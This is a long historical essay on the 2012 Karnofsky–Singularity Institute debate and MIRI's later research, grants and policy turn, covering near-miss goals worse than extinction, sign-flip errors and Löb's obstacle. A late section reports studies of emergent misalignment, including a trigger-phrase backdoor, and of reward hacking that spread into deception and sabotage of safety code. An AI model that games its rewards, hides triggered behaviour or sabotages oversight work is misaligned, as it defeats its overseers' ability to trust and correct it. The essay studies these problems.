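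Karnofsky thought the problem was "too big for you and your team". He wanted Friendly AI to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people. Yudkowsky said he would be keener on this if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and nobody had built an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that 90% of the work was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing it would also help careless builders.

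According to the summary published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. Steinhardt and Amodei believed that academics needed only a plain-English description of a problem to help with it. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem himself before he could hand it to anyone else.

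### What expert neglect is evidence of

Karnofsky had treated experts' silence as a sign that something was wrong with SI's arguments. The strength of that sign depends on how those experts would have reacted to a good argument. Suppose someone thinks SI has a 50% chance of being right. If experts ignore 90% of sound arguments from obscure outsiders and 99% of unsound ones, their silence should lower that chance only to about 48%. If experts who study an argument carefully reject 20% of sound ones and 90% of unsound ones, their rejection should lower it to about 18%.

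By Karnofsky's own account, academics choose problems without much regard to importance. If so, most of them would have ignored SI whether or not it was right, so their silence is weak evidence against it. The objections of people who had engaged with SI, such as Amodei and Steinhardt, deserved more weight. These people mostly disagreed with SI about what AI would be like and how to make it safe, but they did not dismiss the subject.

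One exchange at the October meeting shows why such disagreement was useful. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky made an exception for a newer kind, deep belief networks, because he thought researchers understood them better. Neural networks later dominated AI, so a team that had assumed they would not would have prepared for the wrong kind of AI.

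Yudkowsky was more perceptive about how researchers behaved. He said they looked for methods that worked before trying to understand them, and used the methods even when that attempt failed. Steinhardt didn't think this was quite right, but it describes well how companies later developed large language models. Specialists knew more about which methods were promising, but that didn't make them better judges of the dangers.

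Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook Muehlhauser had cited, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, later became prominent advocates of research on AI safety. This is some evidence that Yudkowsky was right about the danger and too pessimistic about others working on it. It also supports Karnofsky's view that a wider field could form. The experts' change of mind did not answer Karnofsky's objection to the plan and the people who would carry it out, because he had already accepted in 2011 that an Unfriendly AI would threaten human existence.

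## 2012 to today: whether almost-right goals could be worse than extinction

In his first objection, Karnofsky counted a launch as a failure if the result was "essentially equivalent to what a UFAI would bring about". He treated a failed Friendly AI as about as bad as an Unfriendly one. Some readers on LessWrong thought it could be much worse. An AI that is indifferent to people would probably kill them, because it could use their atoms and planet for something else. An AI built around human values has a reason to keep people, or minds like theirs, in existence. If its goals narrowly miss what the designers intended, it might keep them in conditions worse than death.

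Karnofsky's claim was about the risk of extinction, so SI could answer it by showing that its work lowered that risk. But if some near misses are worse than extinction, a project could make extinction less likely and still make the future worse on average.

### The 2012 comment thread

One reader made this argument in May 2012 in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion. The reader gave a universe without minds a score of zero and pointed out that some futures would score below zero. The reader argued that as the Singularity Institute made an ordinary Unfriendly AI less likely, it would make a "semi-FAI" more likely, an AI that doesn't wipe out humanity but produces a world worse than an empty one.

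Muehlhauser replied that only a pretty specific kind of semi-FAI would do this, and he preferred to call it "evil AI". He asked whether evil AI was more or less likely if the creators of the first AGIs explicitly aimed for Friendliness. The reader tentatively thought it was more likely. Muehlhauser accepted that this was possible, asked for reasons, and hoped that a Friendly AI team would reconsider its plans if it came to believe this.

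Someone else in the thread wrote that the easiest way to make an evil AI is to "try to build an FAI and get the sign of something wrong". If a program minimises a score that it should have maximised, its description of what people value becomes a description of what to destroy. The same mistake does much less harm in an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people. A paperclip maximiser with its sign reversed would get rid of paperclips, but it would not aim to make anyone suffer.

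Will Newsome, a regular commenter, was unsure which kind of project was more dangerous. He thought an AI designed to be Friendly would probably have more stable goals than a messier one. SI wanted that stability, but stability would also preserve a mistake, and the AI might reject an influence that would have improved it, seeing it as "blackmail". Newsome also doubted that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, because it would gain little and might offend somebody more powerful, such as an alien AI hiding in the solar system or whoever was running our world as a simulation.

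Yudkowsky answered that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly". He meant that an AI pursuing almost any goal one could write down would kill people as a side effect, without any reason to be cruel. He allowed for one exception, "timeless trade", in which agents that cannot communicate strike bargains by predicting each other's choices. If that worked in practice, an indifferent AI might give people a fate much better than death or much worse, and he could not say which. He wished that everyone except decision theorists working on Friendly AI would stop talking about it. Another reader found this alarming, because an isolated team would be building a superintelligence while discouraging outsiders from discussing how it would make decisions.

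Yudkowsky's answer leaves Muehlhauser's question open. It covers goals that nobody chose with people in mind, and the near-miss argument already assumes that AIs with such goals would kill people without prolonged suffering. Muehlhauser was asking about the much smaller set of goals that a Friendly AI team might reach by mistake.

### What lies close to a Friendly AI

Another reply to Muehlhauser linked to *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, an essay by a game developer, which claims that "the true monsters" are among the designs that are nearly Friendly. In one example, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes, by reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that humanity is like a sick old dog and should be put down. It releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy until they die. Another AI cuts each person's brain in two to satisfy the slightly different desires of the two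 halves. The developer found it hard to think of any flaw in Friendliness that would leave the AI working but not be horrific.

These examples are horrible, but the virus is hardly worse than extinction, since everybody dies happy. Nor is Yudkowsky's AI whose goals leave out boredom, so that it repeats one wonderful moment forever. Most people would score that future near zero, not far below it. To be worse than extinction, an AI has to keep minds in existence and give them bad lives. An AI told to keep as many people alive as possible, with no instructions about how they feel, could do both.

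The draft also argues that an ordinary AI may be less deadly than SI supposed. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it was not aimed at protecting other species, yet humans sign treaties to protect whales. Readers objected that this was a single example, and that an indifferent AI would kill people for even a slight advantage.

One of them made the better objection that people are not intelligent or reliable enough to get so close to a Friendly AI, and are far more likely to build an AI that simply kills everyone. If so, Karnofsky's doubts about SI's competence make this particular danger smaller, because an incompetent team is more likely to produce an ordinary Unfriendly AI than a near miss.

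Some terrible outcomes don't require a programming mistake. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) describes an AI that protects the minds its designers cared about and ignores "voiceless" ones, such as the animals in a detailed simulation of the past. Religious fundamentalists who thought sinners deserved punishment, or other designers who wanted to punish an outgroup, might build an AI to do so. A third AI might value happiness and dislike suffering. Like a paperclip maximiser, it would still allow accidental suffering during its expansion if preventing it would delay the creation of a vast number of happy minds. The punishing AI and the happiness-seeking AI would both do what their designers intended, so they are examples of the catastrophic intentions that Karnofsky worried about.

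### Tomasik's two near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to prevent suffering, explored the idea in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He starts with a toy case called SignFlip, in which an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, V, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips one bit in its memory, and the AI maximises −V instead. The more accurately V describes what people care about, the more accurately the AI can produce the opposite. If campaigners had persuaded the designers to care about insects, the AI would torment insects as well.

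Engineers could guard against cosmic rays with memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, and against human slips by having separate teams write the function independently. Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic, but he points out that people do make such errors and gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a fake security warning by email. An aide asked the campaign's computer staff about it. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that the warning was legitimate and that Podesta should set a new password. Delavan said later that he had meant to type "illegitimate". His almost-right reply led to hackers getting into the account, which he was trying to prevent, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

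In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it makes suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks this is a little more realistic than SignFlip. Each mind would also suffer far less, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

The safest goal depends on which error occurs. If the AI valued only happiness and gave suffering no weight, a reversed sign would make it prevent happiness but give it no reason to create pain. Without the reversal, the same AI would fill the universe with minds, which makes MisconfiguredMinds possible. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would not create those minds, but a reversed sign would make it the worst of all, because it would then try to create suffering.

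Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show that even a small chance of error could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that tries to minimise suffering can at best remove that millionth, but if the sign of its goal were reversed, it would add nearly all the rest. Giving an AI this goal would therefore increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversed sign was more than about one in a million. A small chance of a reversed sign would have little effect on the expected number of paperclips, because a paperclip maximiser could make an enormous number of them and a reversed one could destroy only the few that would otherwise exist.

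Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. It counts only suffering, so someone who also values happiness would weigh a very large benefit against the risk. The figure of one in a million also depends entirely on a guess about how much suffering the future will hold.

He also compares research on AI goals to the Laffer curve in economics, according to which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no research, nobody tries to give the AI human values, so a near miss is almost impossible. With perfect research, the AI gets the right values. The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between the two. SI was still laying the groundwork for its theory in 2012, so it was presumably on the rising side of the curve, where more research increases this risk. Its supporters could reply that continued research is the way to reach the falling side, but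 that would mean passing through the most dangerous region, and nobody knows how wide it is.

Tomasik is not sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition and might simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it plan. This contradicts what Yudkowsky and his critics assumed in 2012, that indifferent AIs would kill people without creating further suffering. It also means that an ordinary AGI project has some chance of producing an outcome worse than extinction.

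### Keeping the design away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last updated in December 2017, Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep an AGI far away from any design that could lead to a "hyperexistential risk", or a fate worse than death. He defines this as any outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains an exact statement of human values, V, breaks this rule, because an AI that maximises V is very close to one that maximises −V. Such an AI might also invite extortion, because anyone who wanted to threaten it would know that the most effective threat was to minimise V.

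He considers an apparently easy fix. The designers could add a term W to the utility function that makes writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible event. If a fault then reversed the function's sign, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, killing everyone but torturing no one.

Yudkowsky argues that this fix would fail in an AI that can rewrite itself. The AI would try to prevent the string from appearing, and it could infer that anyone would write the string only because W mentions it, so the best way to satisfy W would be to delete W from the next version of itself. The designers might instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway and that nobody minds, but they would have to give it so little weight that the AI didn't spend all its effort on preventing it.

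He prefers to leave most human values out of an early AGI. The machine would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that its operators had not approved. It would contain no description of what people fear more than death, so a reversed sign in its goals could not make it pursue those outcomes. If people label its training examples, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad", so that its goals did not distinguish between them.

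Yudkowsky does not think designers can keep their distance from extinction in the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. They can only try to prevent the errors that lead there. He compares this to building a calculator that adds 17 and 17, which is very close to one that gives −34, so engineers take care to build the right one. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so he thinks staying away from them is possible and worthwhile.

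This advice conflicts with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. An AI that works out what humanity would want if it knew more would also have the information to work out what humanity would most dread. Yudkowsky accepts this and writes that an early AGI should not try to infer human values in general. The machine that Karnofsky objected to in 2012 would have been a poor choice for a first AGI by Yudkowsky's later standards.

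Yudkowsky partly acknowledges a weakness in the proposal when he says that simple faults might still lead such an AI to the full set of human values. An AI that deals with people needs to predict them, so it will learn what they fear even if its goals don't refer to those fears. Large language models learn this from ordinary writing. Designers can try to keep the knowledge out of the AI's goals, but an AI that knows what people dread may come to aim for it too easily for the proposal to work.

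### How bad the worse outcome has to be

Some invented numbers help to show when near misses would make a Friendly attempt a mistake. Give success a score of 1, extinction a score of 0, and the outcome worse than extinction a score of −k. Then compare an AGI built by people aiming for Friendliness with one built by people who are not. The Friendly attempt has the higher expected score only if

gain in the chance of success > k × gain in the chance of the worse outcome

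Suppose an ordinary AGI has a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of the worse outcome, and an attempt at Friendly AI raises these to 10% and 1%. The increases are 0.09 and 0.009, so the attempt is better only if k is less than 0.09 / 0.009, or 10.

| k | Expected score, ordinary AGI | Expected score, Friendly attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.09 | −0.9 |

In every row, the Friendly attempt lowers the chance of extinction from 98.9% to 89%, but if k is 100, the attempt is still ten times as bad as the alternative. The earlier formula for when an attempt increases risk treated all catastrophes alike, which amounts to setting k to zero.

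Anyone can find their own k by asking what gamble between success and the worse outcome they would consider as good as certain extinction. For someone with a k of 10, that gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of success. People who think that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering on a vast scale have a very large k, and they should reject the attempt unless it adds almost nothing to the chance of the worse outcome.

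The result depends just as much on the probabilities, which are harder to estimate. If the Friendly attempt raised the chance of the worse outcome only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the limit on k would be 90. An increase to 5% would lower the limit to less than 2. If an ordinary AGI were more likely than the Friendly attempt to cause terrible suffering, as Tomasik thinks possible, any attempt that improved the chance of success would be worthwhile whatever k was.

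Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that such outcomes deserve as much attention as extinction. They call these outcomes suffering risks, or s-risks, and consider them comparable to extinction in severity and probability. This is much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky's view that they are a small target. But Sotala and Gloor's claim covers suffering from every cause, including indifferent AIs, and they think a superintelligent AI could help prevent it. The threshold depends only on how much a Friendly attempt raises the probability of the worse outcome, and a high total risk doesn't show that the attempt adds to it.

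### Sign errors and emergent misalignment in real systems

A reversed sign has already produced something like Tomasik's toy case on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text. The training rewarded the model for text that people preferred and penalised it for straying too far from natural English. The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text.

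A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would ordinarily have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought low ratings while still writing fluently. It soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training run and found the problem only afterwards. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

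This is good evidence that competent programmers can make a sign error and that the system can keep working afterwards. It also supports Yudkowsky's advice about labels, because the raters had singled out one kind of text as especially bad, and the reversed model learned to write it. But the researchers lost only a night's training, because they could read the output, find the bug and start again, which they could not have done with the AI that SI expected to build.

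Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a more surprising result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contain nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

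The researchers also trained control models to find out what caused the change. One trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did one trained on the same insecure code, in examples where the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough. From the apparent intention behind the code, the original model seems to have learned roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. In a further experiment, a model wrote insecure code and became hostile on other subjects only when a trigger phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would have found little wrong. When *Nature* published an extended version of the work in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers up to 50% of the time in some models.

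Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why the bad behaviour spreads in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty during training to stop its behaviour changing elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model became bad in general, because behaving badly across the board fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable. This suggests that models have a broad, easily reached pattern of bad conduct close to their good conduct, much as in the near-miss argument. The models probably acquired this pattern from human writing, which includes many villains as well as helpful people.

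In those experiments the researchers chose bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to an accidental error. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks Anthropic had used, where cheating could earn full marks. The scoring was almost right. It rewarded passing the tests, but the designers wanted working programs. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of this spread to other settings, even though the model still cheated.

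These results show that a small error in what a developer rewards can make an AI hostile rather than just slightly less useful. They are much weaker evidence that an AGI would create a fate worse than extinction. The hostile models answered most questions normally, and they imitated malice in text and short tasks rather than pursuing one reversed goal by every available means. The damage was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour.

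They also affect Muehlhauser's question about which kind of project is more likely to produce an evil AI. In 2012 the alternative to a Friendly attempt was an AGI whose builders had given little thought to human values. By 2026 the companies that build the most capable models all train them on human writing and then on human judgements of good conduct. None has proved its models Friendly, but all are aiming somewhere near human values, so their mistakes could also be near misses. A project like SI's would add less to the chance of the worse outcome than the commenters supposed, because the default path already carries much of that risk.

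## 2013 onwards: what the institute's research produced and how Karnofsky changed his mind

MIRI never launched a Friendly AI or had a complete design for one. When it took its present name in 2013, it was shifting from building a movement to mathematical research. Its plans soon began to differ from the one Karnofsky had criticized.

Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein described the new programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They named three challenges: designing an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and ensuring that the AI helps its programmers correct it. They included the third because they thought mistakes in early systems were inevitable. In Karnofsky's scenario, by contrast, the designers had to be right before they switched the machine on. Soares and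 Fallenstein also kept to problems whose solutions would help people build safe AI specifically, rather than powerful AI in general, which partly met the worry that publishing would help careless builders.

MIRI's researchers used chess to explain the kind of theory they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed what Poe had missed by describing an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but knowing what the ideal player would do lets programmers say what their shortcuts approximate. MIRI wanted an equally clear description of general intelligence, so that designers would know why a system should keep working outside its tests.

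### An agent that has to trust its successor

In 2004 Yudkowsky said that making an AI preserve its goal as it rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, about why this was not straightforward. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it can make a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn.

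Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply and takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action keeps the water safe. It is considering handing over to a faster program that follows the same rule. It can't predict the faster program's decisions in detail, because then it would already be as clever as its successor. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe.
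2. If T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The first AI can't prove the second step in T, even though it already relies on T's proofs when the city's water is at stake. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if T proves "if T contains a proof of P, then P is true", T must also prove P itself.

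The argument is short. Write □P for "T contains a proof of P", and suppose that T proves □P → P. By a method that goes back to Kurt Gödel, we can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to □L → P, or "if T contains a proof of L, then P". Then:

1. Suppose T contains a proof of L. That is in effect a proof of □L → P. T can also check the proof of L, which gives it a proof of □L. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
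2. We assumed that T proves □P → P, so T also proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T contains a proof of L, it proves □L, and from step 2 it proves P.

P could be any statement. If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would therefore prove everything, including that pouring arsenic into the reservoir keeps the water safe, and the AI couldn't use T's proofs to tell what is true. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can form sentences like L, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

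The AI could trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Call the basic system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ makes the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten replacements the latest version uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor. Designers could start with a billion levels instead of ten. When a reviewer suggested something like this, Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered that MIRI had no plan to run such an agent. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and he wanted to understand that gap.

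The obstacle supports Karnofsky's suspicion that a plan nobody can test will contain errors its designers haven't noticed, since SI had relied on this step for years. But researchers found the error without building anything, which is what SI had said theory was for. The error was also fairly safe, because an AI that strictly followed the rule would refuse to replace itself. The danger would come later, if impatient developers relaxed the rule to let the AI proceed.

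It is less clear that the problem matters for real systems. People trust their future selves without proving anything. MIRI's *New report* (2015) conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best model then available of how an agent might reason about a smarter one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) described the positive results as still limited to certain kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. SI had planned a maximiser, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. It credited Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he had not shown that such agents do tile.

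### What Karnofsky withdrew in 2016

On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had revised his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community, and what makes an idea promising. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of SI's early supporters later joined them. By then Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that GiveWell Labs had become. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

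In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have a community of experts, and that they ignored SI because they knew of a strong argument against it. His best guess was that the argument concerned tools and agents. He therefore saw the tool proposal as both a safer way to build AI and an explanation for the experts' silence.

He began to doubt the explanation after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SI's topics, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer, so he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much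 favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

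He also gave up much of his low opinion of the community around SI. He had considered its members overambitious and prone to drawing startling conclusions from thin arguments. He now thought that some of them, especially Carl Shulman, had studied their subjects deeply, and that effective altruists were the closest thing his organisation had to a peer group. He thought their early attention to AI showed insight.

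The third change is more relevant to his first objection, which relied partly on his distrust of untested plans. Karnofsky wrote that he had started with a fairly extreme belief in feedback loops, which examples from history had moderated. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC had produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used simple principles to reach positions that now look prescient, such as support for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky still thought that effective altruists gave feedback loops too little weight.

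These examples do little to show that an untested launch would be safer. Bentham's readers could accept some of his conclusions and reject others, and parliaments took generations to act on them. A laboratory that pursues a bad idea wastes its money. Neither case resembles a machine that nobody can correct once it is running, so Karnofsky could moderate his general principle and still object to SI's plan.

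Karnofsky changed his view of tools less than people might expect. He still saw potential in them, but also "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible". He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. He now thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers, whereas in 2012 he had guessed that such transparency was generally possible.

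Karnofsky does not say in the account that an AI with a checked proof of Friendliness would probably be safe, nor does he revise his 90% estimate. In the earlier formula for the change in risk, he raised p, the danger of the default path, and left q, the chance that a Friendly AI launch goes well, unchanged. Suppose p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because the tools he was counting on may never arrive. If the project has a 5% chance of launching first and a 10% chance of success, it still adds risk, but 1.5 percentage points instead of 3.

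Karnofsky said that he had understood the arguments he rejected in 2012, and that he had changed his mind gradually because of new observations, not because he had discovered a fallacy. He added that readers who still held his old views would not necessarily be unreasonable.

### The grants and the outside reviews

On the same day, MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy was giving it $500,000 for the coming year, its largest grant until then. Karnofsky, who had advised against donating to SI in 2012, helped decide on the grant.

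Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results. Four technical advisers reviewed them: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed all but the newest result, which MIRI was still keeping confidential. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

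The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the five pieces together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The clearest exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that built a limited form of self-trust into HOL, a system for checking proofs. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it, but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any program that updates itself, and that the method might fail at scale in ways nobody could yet predict.

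The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. One of them wrote that Löb's obstacle was probably not an issue for real AI systems, which would use logic when useful but would not work by proving theorems. Soares replied that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably fail too.

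Soares traced the dispute to two deeper disagreements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to make a superhuman AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could do more to change what kind of AI came first. He could still be right about the first point. The second looks weak after ten years in which companies built the leading AI systems with deep learning and MIRI's theory did not change that.

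MIRI had predicted that, without time for far more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but outsiders also had no practical way to tell progress from failure, which was close to Karnofsky's complaint in 2012.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided the research did not justify that much. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its assessment, and partly because MIRI had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of aligning an AI's values. It also hoped MIRI would bring more technical people into the field and make their approaches more varied.

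The only kind of harm in Open Philanthropy's list of reservations came from how MIRI communicated. MIRI was often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and Open Philanthropy believed that this had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. The list does not include any danger that MIRI would launch a flawed AI, or that its theorems would help someone else build one. The omission is striking because Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy. Perhaps he no longer expected MIRI to reach the point of launching an AI, and research that seemed to have little potential to reduce the risk would presumably have little potential to raise it either.

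Open Philanthropy increased its support a year later, to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of "logical induction", the result that MIRI had kept confidential during the reviews. Logical induction is a way to reason about mathematical facts that one hasn't yet worked out. Someone who hasn't computed a distant digit of π, for example, ought to give a 10% probability that it is a 5, but ordinary probability theory would assign 1 or 0, because the digit either is a 5 or isn't. MIRI's researchers had one method that respected logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1, and another that learned from patterns, such as the frequency of 5s so far. The simple versions of the two methods did not work together, but logical induction combined their advantages.

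A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed this work very favourably. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its other advisers' views, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2019 it granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and saw the arguments for and against much as before. Both later grants were for general support. Open Philanthropy made all three grants for a small chance of valuable theory and for MIRI's influence on other people, not to endorse the 2012 plan.

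### Private research, a failed programme and the turn to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which it hoped would lead to a new basis for building AI. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers little by little to improve the results. Soares feared that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted a method that was transparent from the start. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, he said the new work involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions quickly. This was a step towards the feedback Karnofsky had asked for. By then MIRI had also adopted a more modest goal. It was working towards an AI that could safely perform limited tasks, rather than an autonomous one that would carry out humanity's extrapolated volition.

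In the update, Soares also announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research and, he thought, gave outsiders little. Another was that researchers reported thinking more freely in private, because they did not first have to consider whether an insight might be dangerous to publish.

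That danger was the reason closest to the 2012 debate. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for the result of a calculation, which shows how large the rounding error could be, but it does not make computers faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. If a theory of safe AI had similar effects, publishing it might speed up the development of unsafe AI. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have.

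He took seriously the possibility Wei Dai had raised in 2012, that outsiders would build on the institute's papers and nobody could stop them. Secrecy reduces that danger, but it also leaves fewer people able to find mistakes, which was another of Karnofsky's worries. MIRI admitted that it would receive less useful criticism and find it harder to recruit researchers, and that donors would struggle to judge its work. It still expected the research to go faster.

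Two years later Soares reported that the new line of research had "at this point, largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Because the details were private, outside researchers could not tell which explanation was right or learn much from the failure. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI was spending slightly more than $7.4 million that year, about 15 times SI's annual budget in 2011.

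The decision counts in MIRI's favour on one point. Wei Dai had feared that a Friendly AI team would be unable to give up after years of work, but MIRI's leaders abandoned their favourite project after about three years and said so publicly. Stopping was easier for them than in the case Dai feared, though, because their research was going too slowly and he was worried about a team that seemed to be succeeding.

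MIRI continued some of its older mathematical work on a smaller scale and spent the next two years looking for a better plan, but did not find one in technical research. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this "a major shift in focus". MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and governments and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected.

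Not everyone agreed with the change. In a note to the update, a colleague called Lisa argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and that it should hire more people to do experiments. A reader of MIRI's update thought the problem had not been shown to be hopeless, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to it, many of them with similar assumptions.

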